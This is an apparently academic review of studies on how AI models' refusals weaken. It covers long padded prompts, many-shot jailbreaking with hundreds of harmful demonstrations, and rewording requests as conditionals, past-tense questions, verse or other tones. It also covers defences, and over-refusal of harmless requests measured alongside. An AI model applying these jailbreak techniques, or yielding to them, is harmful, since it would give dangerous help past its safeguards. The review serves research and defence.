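
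The effect on the rest of a model's behaviour varied by family. With four or more pad tokens, the quality of the Llama 2 models' ordinary answers dropped sharply, and longer runs of padding made some answers incoherent. The Gemma models' activations and answer quality stayed fairly stable. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models whose activations changed less, yet its compliance with harmful requests rose almost tenfold. A small average change in activations therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

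### Inferred harm, long reasoning and long conversations

In AgentHarm, the task description contains the harmful request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) that models are less reliable when they have to infer a harmful aim from a long context. The 15 models they tested usually avoided helping with a harmful request stated outright, even in a long text. When the aim was implicit, more reasoning effort improved safety in the models on which they varied it, but did not eliminate unsafe answers. Some of the models could still infer comparable harmless aims almost perfectly, so an inability to infer aims from long contexts does not fully explain the unsafe answers.

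*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal refusal signal weakens as a model's reasoning grows longer. The two results can both be true. Reasoning about a request's consequences may help a model notice harm, while long reasoning about something else puts more text between the request and the answer, much as padding does.

In a long conversation, pressure from the user for a harmful answer may also affect the model's replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. In a longer run of one model, the replies did not recover even when the user's later messages became safer. Earlier messages seem to have a lasting effect, but because these messages applied pressure, the result does not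 show that a harmless conversation of the same length would have the same effect.

### Where the studies disagree

Results conflict on whether relevant padding leads to more harm than unrelated padding. GPT-4.1-nano had its highest harm scores with unrelated fiction, followed by related prose, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no clear order. In LongSafety, by contrast, relevant documents led to the most harm. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that long relevant text raised harmful compliance in some models, and that the position of the request mattered.

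The results disagree partly because the researchers measured harm differently. An AgentHarm agent has to complete several tool calls to earn a high harm score, so any padding that distracts it lowers the score. A chat model can fail a LongSafety case with a single harmful paragraph. The related texts also differed in purpose, as Hadeliya and colleagues chose background reading that would not help with the task, while Lu and colleagues attached documents that the model was supposed to use.

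The position of the request also had different effects in two studies. Hadeliya and colleagues' agents completed more of the harmful tasks when the task came after the padding, because they kept more of their ability. Shah and colleagues' chat models were generally safer when the request came last. Both results could occur if a request near the end of the prompt is easier to follow and also easier to recognize as harmful. The gain in ability may matter more for an agent with a long task, and the gain in recognition for a chat model that can already write the answer. LongSafety cannot settle this because it combines the two positions into one score.

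Agents and chat models refuse differently even without padding. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it. The models still represented the harm internally but had a different threshold for refusing. Comparing a padded agent with an unpadded chat model would therefore mix the effects of length and tools.

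### Repairs and newer models

If distance from the request weakens refusal, repeating the request should help. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests this idea in models that work with images as well as text. These models became more likely to answer harmful requests as tool outputs accumulated. They refused these requests more often when the researchers inserted the original request and image again just before the final answer. This fix needs no retraining, but it comes too late to prevent harm from earlier tool calls.

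Reminding a model to be safe also helps somewhat. When Lu and colleagues added safety instructions to LongSafety's prompts, all four models they tested gave safe answers more often. A large gap in safety between short and long inputs remained, especially for the open models.

Whether shortening the input helps depends on the method. Some systems use a separate network, called an encoder, to compress a long text into an internal form that the main model can read. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that this compression substantially lowered refusals of harmful prompts in several model families, while refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero. The harm gap therefore shrank even though the model had less to process.

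OpenAI and Anthropic have published related results for newer models, but neither set of results shows how the refusal rate changes when the same request comes with 1,000, 50,000 or 200,000 tokens of harmless text. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol with harmful requests to agents and in high-risk situations where the danger emerges from the broader context. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so the improvement does not come from refusing more of everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 divides its harmful-request tests into single-turn and multi-turn ones and lists long context under capabilities.

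## What many demonstrations do, and whether their content matters

A demonstration is an example question and answer placed in the prompt before the real question. Unlike harmless padding, it shows the model how to answer. A long prompt can hold hundreds of demonstrations, and when they show an assistant answering harmful questions, some models start to answer harmful questions too. Researchers disagree about whether models learn this from the examples or simply handle long inputs badly.

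### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the prompt alone, with no change to the model's parameters. For example, a model shown a few English words paired with their French translations will translate the next English word without being told to. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that large numbers of examples can override biases from a model's original training that a handful of examples cannot.

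*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats each demonstration as evidence about which kind of answer the prompt calls for. The evidence adds up, but more slowly than the number of demonstrations N:

log odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + k × N^d, with d below 1

The starting value b is very low for a behaviour that safety training discourages. With the invented values b = −6, k = 1 and d = 0.5, the chance of the behaviour is 2% after 4 demonstrations, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Evidence that accumulates smoothly can therefore produce a fairly sudden change in what the model does.

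Some of this accumulation is visible inside models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token of a harmful request. After one harmful demonstration, the activations resembled those for harmful prompts. They shifted gradually as the researchers added more demonstrations, and after 16 they resembled those for harmless prompts. The researchers interpret this drift as temporarily equivalent to training on the same examples, but their derivation is an approximation that holds only for small changes. The experiment used only harmful demonstrations, so part of the drift could come from the prompt's length.

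### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of the effect in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They gave Claude 2.0, then Anthropic's main model, up to 205 harmful demonstrations, or nearly 70,000 tokens. In each of four categories, the model gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests or fewer after eight demonstrations, and to between 39% and 73% after 205.

The researchers also measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, L = −log P(harmful answer), which falls as the answer becomes more probable. It can reveal a change long before a harmful answer appears in a sample of replies. Across models and tasks, L fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations n:

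L(n) = C × n^(−a)

C is the value of L after one demonstration, and a sets how fast L falls. If a = 0.5, quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves L, because 4^(−0.5) = 1/2. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line. C sets its height and a sets its slope. The full version adds a constant K, below which L cannot fall.

Safety training could change either C or a. The table shows L for an invented model and for two ways of making it safer.

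| Demonstrations | C = 8, a = 0.5 | C doubled to 16 | a halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At L = 1, the harmful answer has a probability of e^(−1), or 37%. The original model reaches that point after 64 demonstrations. Doubling C delays it to 256, and halving a delays it to 4,096. But in a test with fewer than 16 demonstrations, the model with the doubled C would look safer than the one with the halved a. If training reduced a to zero, more demonstrations would have no effect.

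Anil and colleagues found that training mostly changed *C*. Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start, but *L* then fell about as fast as before. They also trained models to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful demonstrations and tested them with up to 30. This too raised *C* but barely changed *a*, whether they used supervised fine-tuning (further training on model answers) or reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes this kind of repair as merely delaying the jailbreak.

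A higher C may be enough in practice if the context length is limited. When a is small, raising C can greatly increase the number of demonstrations required. With a = 0.1, doubling C multiplies that number by 2^10, or 1,024. But Anil and colleagues found that combining demonstrations with another jailbreak could make harmful answers more likely at every length, which would offset some of that increase.

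#### Why the slope is hard to change

L fell in the same way on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. This suggests that harmful demonstrations work through ordinary in-context learning. If so, a fix that reduces a could also make a model worse at learning useful tasks from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher a on many tasks, which made them both better at learning from examples and easier to mislead with them.

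The researchers offered a simple account of how a power law could arise. In it, one attention head averages information from n demonstrations, and the rest of the model turns that average into a probability of a harmful answer. The random error in the average has a variance proportional to 1/n. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, so the expected probability differs from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/n. The exponent in this account is always 1, but the measured exponents varied with model size, so the account shows only that simple averaging can produce power laws.

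*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) examines whether training changes only a model's starting expectations or also what it has learned about each kind of behaviour. In experiments with artificial data, fine-tuning changed both, but it changed the starting expectations of larger models much more slowly. A change in starting expectations is roughly a change in C.

### Fine-tuning and input cleaning

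Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reported that training can flatten the slope after all. They first confirmed that L also fell as a power law on Llama 3.1 8B, then tried two defences, separately and together.

The first was input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and an operator can delete any that appear inside a user's message. An attacker then has to use substitutes, and the model may not recognize the result as a conversation. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long runs of bad demonstrations that ended in a proper reply. Half of the bad runs used the standard markers and half used substitutes.

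The table shows the percentage of inappropriate replies after the largest number of demonstrations tested, usually 48. Each figure averages the verdicts of two judge models on 100 replies.

| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
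| Insults to the user | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Input cleaning was enough for harmful questions but not for insults. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, so combining the two defences could improve almost nothing further. The combination did improve L, which was higher than with either defence alone on three of the four sets.

Even with both defences, L fell slowly on the first set of harmful questions as demonstrations increased. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers to these questions after about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They could not check this estimate because they limited inputs to 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's context length. Other researchers have run the same model with a context length of 128,000 tokens.

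Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning succeeded where the earlier attempt failed because it included substitute markers. Without those, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training examples. The difference between training and test lengths may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested on about as many as they trained on, so their result does not yet show that the slope stays flat beyond the lengths used in training.

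Fine-tuning made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, and it learned a number-pattern task from examples as well as before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance. In long, harmless conversations, however, judges preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect more varied training conversations to fix this.

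### Warnings and refusals inside the prompt

Operators can also add their own text to the prompt, which requires no training. When Anil and colleagues put a short warning before and after a prompt with 205 demonstrations, the rate of harmful answers to requests involving deception fell from 61% to 2%. Putting twenty examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%. The researchers did not measure how the warning affected harmless requests.

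The position of the added text may explain much of this difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues put a single example of a refusal in different places. On HarmBench requests, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful compliance rate of 63.5% without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the request. With the example after the request, over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen, and scores on general ability tests fell by less than a point.

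The researchers say that the refusal pushes the model's representation of the request back towards the harmful region. That cannot be literally true in these models, because the refusal comes after the request and a token's representation cannot depend on later tokens. The refusal must have its effect later, when the model begins its reply. A recent example of refusing may be a stronger cue than many earlier examples of complying.

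The newer models in this study were much more resistant without any defence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to about 10% of HarmBench requests. With 256 demonstrations, the rate was 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The paper is inconsistent about how many demonstrations produced some of its other figures, so these results are better for comparing models than for estimating how the rate changes with the number of demonstrations. Separate guard models can also help. Those tested on LongGuard caught all prompts of this type once the software split them into chunks.

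### The case that length matters more than content

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that models learn harm from the examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of context and varied its content. Each prompt began with either an ordinary request to be helpful or one of two hostile instructions meant to switch off the model's safeguards.

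With a hostile instruction, harmful compliance peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, which is only two to four typical demonstrations, then declined, and rose again near the maximum length. With the ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted, and the main change was a rise in harmful compliance near the maximum.

The researchers then used one of the hostile instructions to compare different contents:

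- **Number:** They filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or about 2,000 harmful demonstrations. Compliance followed the length of the context, and the number of demonstrations affected only when the decline began.
- **Topic:** Demonstrations about six kinds of harm had similar effects, and a mixture did no better than a single topic. Anil and colleagues had found the opposite, that a varied set carried over to a new topic and a narrow one did not.
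- **Harmfulness:** Harmless questions and answers led to as much harmful compliance as harmful ones, and in the Llama models to more.
- **Format:** Ordinary essays had a strong effect on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model, but the early peak came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Meaningless text and repeats of one example also worked on the Llama models, while the Qwen models were more resistant to both.

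Kim and colleagues concluded that context length is the main factor and that the content of the examples matters little.

### How far that conclusion holds

Most of these comparisons had a hostile instruction in the prompt, so they show how added text changes the effect of that instruction, not whether harmless text has the same effect by itself. With the ordinary instruction, the evidence for an effect of length comes mainly from the rise near 128,000 tokens. The researchers did not report scores on harmless tasks at each length, so they could not rule out the capability confound.

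The same gap makes the decline in the middle of the curves hard to interpret. More demonstrations can hurt performance on harmless tasks too. *AdapShot* (2026), which describes a method for choosing how many examples to use, reports 86% accuracy for one model with about 60 examples and 68% with a fixed set of 256. The decline that Kim and colleagues saw may therefore have little to do with safety.

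The choice of requests also limits the results. Kim and colleagues used only 50 requests, after removing any that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 or GPT-4o answered without demonstrations. With 50 requests, a compliance rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Reshuffling the examples across five runs reduces noise from the order of the examples, but not from the selection of requests. Removing the less clear-cut requests may also have removed those on which harmful examples would have had the most influence.

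The two studies also relied on different measures. Kim and colleagues graded replies and rejected L as a measure of success, partly because it tends to fall as any context gets longer. In one of their tests, L fell steadily for Llama 3.1 8B while harmful compliance stayed near zero for most numbers of demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that measures like L are a limited guide to how well a model performs after many examples. A power law in L therefore does not predict how many harmful answers a model will give. But Anil and colleagues measured replies too, and found large increases, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole disagreement.

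Other studies found Llama 3.1 8B less resistant to harmful demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery measured inappropriate reply rates of 21.5% to 45% on harmful questions, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured 63.5% on HarmBench. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may contribute to the difference. They took most of theirs from public datasets, which developers may already have used for safety training, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

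Their own study also contains evidence that content matters. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat and safety training became more compliant after harmful demonstrations and stayed resistant after harmless ones. The chat version showed the reverse pattern. A plausible explanation is that the training taught the model to resist runs of harmful examples specifically and left it less prepared for other long inputs.

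### Separating learning from length

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of harmful demonstrations while keeping the prompt length constant. For example, every prompt could have 128 demonstrations of equal length, of which 0, 8, 32 or 128 were harmful and the rest harmless. If models learn from the examples, compliance should rise with the number of harmful ones. A second series would keep eight harmful demonstrations and add harmless ones. Any rise in compliance would then come from the added length or the smaller proportion of harmful demonstrations.

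Kim and colleagues came close to a full test with a mixture of demonstrations, half of them harmful, but they used a hostile instruction. Their comparison of different numbers of demonstrations does not settle the question either, because all of them were harmful and they became shorter as their number grew, from about 1,000 tokens each to about 64. A full test would use an ordinary instruction, select requests without reference to the tested models, include harmless requests at every length, and report both L and graded replies.

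Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran a smaller experiment of this type on newer models and got a different result. They gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked unrelated, harmless questions and measured how often the answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned. For comparison, they used safe advice that was within two words of the same length. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in percent.

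| Advice in the prompt | Presented as information | Presented as a pattern to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless, finance | 0.0 | 54.3 |
| Reckless, sports | 1.4 | 54.3 |
| Safe, finance | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe, sports | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Length cannot explain these differences, since the reckless and safe versions were equally long. The model gave bad answers only when the advice was reckless and the prompt presented it as behaviour to imitate. A system message (an instruction from the operator) labelling the advice as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of bad answers from 40–56% to zero in all four tests.

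The experiment shows that a model can respond to the content of examples when length is held constant. It does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because it did not measure refusals of harmful requests. The effect was clear in Gemini and Grok 4.1 but absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. In Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, where the model refused more often.

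## How grammar, register and verbosity change refusals

Rewording a short request can change whether an assistant refuses it, even when the new wording doesn't lengthen it or change its aim. Researchers test this by phrasing one request in several ways, such as a command and a question, and comparing the replies. They also have to check that every version asks for the same thing, because if the meaning has changed, a different decision may be correct.

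### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar collection, and made four new versions of each. These were a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language and back; a Chinese translation; a mixture of English and Chinese; and an indirect or hypothetical question. A language model wrote the questions. Translation software and fixed rules produced the rest, because a chat model might refuse to reword harmful text or quietly tone it down.

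Five models answered each version once, always choosing the most probable next token. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the tested models, judged whether each reply contained usable harmful content. Its verdicts agreed well with a human annotator's on 185 replies (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86). Sonnet also judged that the original intent was kept in 92% of the paraphrases, 94% of the translations and 94% of the mixed-language versions, but only 82% of the indirect questions.

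The table shows harmful compliance rates in percent. The last column counts a request if any of its five wordings got a harmful answer.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
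| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

No wording produced the most harmful compliance in every model. Harmful compliance changed by a statistically significant amount in only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording. It fell in five of them and rose in one, for GPT-4o mini with Chinese translations. The tests could easily have missed moderate effects. In a typical comparison, only 26 of the 370 requests changed verdict, and nearly four-fifths of those had to change in the same direction for a test to detect an effect reliably.

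The last column, however, shows that between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe reply in the original wording but a harmful reply in at least one other wording.

### What a stable average can hide

Suppose that a new wording turns b safe verdicts into unsafe ones and c unsafe verdicts into safe ones, out of N requests. Then

change in the average = (b − c) / N

share of requests that changed = (b + c) / N

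If 13 of 370 requests change in each direction, the average stays the same even though 7% of the verdicts are different.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful compliance was lower in all four new wordings than in the original, and about half as high in three of them. But 48 requests that it handled safely in the original wording got a harmful answer in at least one of the new ones. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss these and conclude that rewording makes the model safer.

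*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a smaller edit. The researchers rewrote requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 so that only the stated beneficiary changed. The model refused 74.8% of the versions meant to help others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. Although these averages are close, the refusal rate differed within 32 of the 88 pairs they could compare, 15 in one direction and 17 in the other. Each version got only four replies, so chance could explain many of these differences.

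Chance is also a concern in Zhou and colleagues' results, because a request with five wordings has five opportunities to get an unsafe reply. To measure random variation, the researchers sent the original wording of each request to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times. DeepSeek-V3's replies nearly always differed in their exact words, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe for either model. Random variation therefore can't account for the 9.2% of requests that became unsafe in a new wording for GPT-4o mini, or the 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers did not repeat this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect.

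Changes in intent do not explain much either. When Zhou and colleagues excluded the versions that changed the request's intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for any wording fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

#### Harmless requests change too

Zhou and colleagues put the 250 safe prompts from XSTest through the same process. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the prompts were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new over-refusals were more common than new harmful answers (14.0% against 5.4%, and 18.0% against 6.2%). Rewording therefore seems to make verdicts less stable in general, not just weaken safeguards. The comparison is loose because the safe prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, and the researchers measured the noise floor only on the harmful ones.

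The effect of wording on harmless work also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that models asked to rate how offensive a text was refused more often when the instructions left them more freedom in how to respond. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under the loosest instructions. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rewording the instructions made little difference.

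A safety test that tried only one wording of each request would have found, on average, 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five wordings. Trying three would have found 85%. These figures apply only to this set of wordings. Three of the four new versions relied on the same translation software, so a more varied set might reveal further failures.

### Eight grammatical forms

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found a worst form that was the same for every model. They used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench, all of which are commands, or imperatives. A language model rewrote each one in seven other forms:

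- a statement (declarative)
- a hypothetical sentence (conditional)
- a phrase built around a noun instead of a verb (nominalized)
- a question in the present, past or future tense
- a question in the passive voice

The researchers checked samples of the rewrites by hand, but gave no figure for how many kept the original intent.

The study tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model responded to each harmful request ten times, with some randomness in its word choice, and failed if any reply was harmful. WildGuard graded the replies and agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 120. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled the reply a refusal but the annotator judged it compliant, so the true failure rates may be slightly higher.

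All 16 models complied with harmful requests most often when the requests were in the conditional form. Compliance was higher with the conditional than with the imperative by 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B, the least affected model, and by 71 points for Apertus 8B, the most affected. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps, and in three of the eight model families the larger model had the bigger gap.

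These results also help explain Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier finding that questions about the past could bypass several models' safeguards. Turning a command into a question about the past changes both the sentence type and the tense. When Klerings and colleagues separated the two, the question form raised harmful compliance by itself, and the past tense raised it further.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

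Klerings and colleagues tested whether rewording a request makes its harm harder for a model to detect. They averaged a model's activations for harmful commands and for harmless ones, then classified new requests by which average they were closer to. This simple probe was right about 70% of the time, both on commands and on the seven other forms, even though it was built only from commands. That accuracy is modest, but the results give no sign that models detect harm less well in the forms they answer more often.

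The researchers then looked for what else might control refusal in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They searched for features that pushed the model towards refusal and were more active for commands than for conditional sentences. One of these had an automatically generated label describing imperative verbs and commands.

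Gemma 2 2B had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms. When Klerings and colleagues strengthened the imperative feature, the model refused all 97. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount made it refuse only 18% of the time. Weakening the imperative feature had less effect, and the model gave harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands it had previously refused. The researchers found features with similar effects in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

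#### The harm gap by grammatical form

Strengthening the feature also made Gemma 2 2B refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests it had been answering. The published counts for this model, based on one reply per request, are enough to calculate the harm gap for each form before any intervention.

| Form | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harm gap (points) |
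|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Declarative | 98 | 30 | 68 |
| Passive question | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| Present question | 89 | 16 | 73 |
| Future question | 88 | 16 | 72 |
| Past question | 83 | 17 | 66 |
| Nominalized | 79 | 13 | 66 |
| Conditional | 76 | 8 | 68 |

When requests were phrased as conditionals instead of imperatives, the model refused 24 fewer harmful requests and 17 fewer harmless ones, so the gap between harmful and harmless refusals shrank by only 7 points. Most of the apparent loss of safety in this model came from refusing less often overall. The passive question separated harmful from harmless requests best.

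Strengthening the feature had the opposite effect. It raised refusals of harmful conditional requests from 76% to 100% and of harmless ones from 8% to about 68%. The harm gap fell from 68 points to about 32, so refusals depended less on whether a request was harmful. In a separate check, three larger models almost never refused 60 everyday requests in the imperative, though these resembled harmful requests less than JailbreakBench's harmless requests do.

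Content still matters more than grammar and vocabulary in at least one other small model, SmolLM2 1.7B. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that actual harm predicted the model's refusals far better than alarming vocabulary did, with regression coefficients of 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for vocabulary.

### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate refusal with commands because commands dominate the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They examined the training data for three open model families and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81% to 87% of the prompts for Olmo 3, 59% to 81% for Apertus and 60% to 82% for Tulu 3, depending on the training stage. About 96% of the prompts were in the active voice.

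The safety examples in the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data complicate this explanation. They had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet models from both families still complied more with other forms. The researchers think the imbalance in the remaining data outweighed the safety examples.

To test the idea directly, they trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the model before any chat training. All three received a sample of Tulu 3's ordinary examples, but one got no safety examples, one got safety examples in the imperative, and one got safety examples in a mixture of forms. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

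| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Imperative examples | Mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Declarative | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalized | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Training on varied examples cut harmful compliance with conditional requests from 85% to 8%, but raised it for commands from 0% to 23%. The worst rate for any form of request therefore fell from 85% to 23%, a smaller improvement than the paper's headline figure. Klerings and colleagues plausibly suggest that compliance with harmful commands rose because the training mixture contained fewer of them to refuse, while most of the ordinary examples still taught the model to obey commands.

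Even the model trained without safety examples complied with 90% of conditional requests and only 38% of commands, so the grammar of the safety examples cannot be the whole cause of the difference. Safety training on commands alone widened that difference from 52 points to 85. Conditional sentences may lead models to give fuller answers, or the automatic judge may grade replies to them differently, which the next section covers.

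Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following changed little between the imperative and mixed versions. The comparison did not include harmless requests, so the effect on the harm gap is unknown.

### Why only one study found a consistent worst form

Zhou and colleagues tested different kinds of rewording from Klerings and colleagues. Translating a command into Chinese, or into Finnish and back, usually leaves it a command. Of Zhou and colleagues' four versions, only the indirect question resembles the forms in the grammar study. It did not significantly raise harmful compliance in any model, perhaps partly because 18% of the indirect questions no longer had the original intent. Some conditional rewrites may also have been milder than the original commands, which would have made answering them more justified, but nobody has measured how often that happened.

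Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial models and the very large DeepSeek-V3, while Klerings and colleagues tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The commercial developers may have trained on more varied requests, but they don't publish enough about their training data to confirm this.

The number of tries probably accounts for much of the difference in size. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to one form of a request and 5% of the time to another, a test with a single reply shows a difference of 4 points. With ten independent tries, the chances of at least one harmful answer rise to about 10% and 40%, a difference of 30 points. Gemma 2 2B shows the same effect: the gap between its worst form and the imperative was 24 points with one reply, in which it always chose the most probable next token, and 60 points with ten randomly varied replies.

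One reply per request better reflects what an ordinary user experiences, while ten tries better reflect what a persistent attacker can do. But a 60-point gap from ten tries and a 6-point gap from one try can come from models that are more alike than those figures suggest.

### Politeness, register and wordiness

The effect of wordiness is harder to study than the effect of grammar. A clean test would lengthen both harmful and harmless requests without adding facts, motives or instructions, keep their register the same, and check that their meaning had not changed. Few published experiments come close to this, and most of them change the framing along with the length. There is especially little direct evidence on academic and casual registers.

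#### Polite and emotional tones

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested the widest range of tones. They put 512 harmful prompts from three collections into 11 styles, including polite, curious, fearful and hostile, and sent them to 16 models. One set of rewrites placed each prompt unchanged inside a fixed frame. GPT-4.1 produced the other set by rewording the prompts freely. It was told to keep their meaning, but the researchers did not report a systematic check that it had.

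They concluded that style can raise harmful compliance by up to 57 points. On the HarmBench prompts, the average compliance rate across the 16 models was 10.4% for the original wording, 19.8% for the fixed frames and 36.1% for the free rewrites. The rates for individual styles were much lower. None exceeded 13.8% on these prompts, and the average over all 11 was 7.4%, below the rate for the original wording. The higher figures therefore seem to come from counting a prompt as a success if any of its 11 versions worked, which would give the restyled prompts 11 tries and the original wording one.

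The single-style results better indicate what each tone does. Curious, fearful and compassionate versions got harmful answers 12% to 14% of the time, slightly more often than the original requests. Hostile and threatening versions got them less than 5% of the time. Polite versions got them 7.8% of the time, so there is no sign here that politeness helps a harmful request on average.

The polite frame adds 34 words of courtesy and no facts, so it also comes closest in the study to pure wordiness. However, the single-style results do not separate the fixed frames from the free rewrites.

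#### Literary register

The largest reported effect of register is in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3 14B gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests in prose and 46.9% of matching requests in verse. However, the verse was on average 3.3 times as long and used different vocabulary, so the result cannot separate the effects of register, length and wording.

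#### Short phrases about format

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, removed words from requests instead of adding them. Many requests combine a subject with a phrase about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of" in "create a list of healthy snacks". The researchers removed such phrases from 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, using only words from the original so that nothing else changed. They checked the results with a model that tests whether one text follows from another, and looked at 100 by hand.

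Of the 36 models tested, 32 complied more often when the phrase was present. The increase tended to be larger for longer and more complex phrases, but the researchers describe these correlations as modest. Newer and larger models were not significantly less affected.

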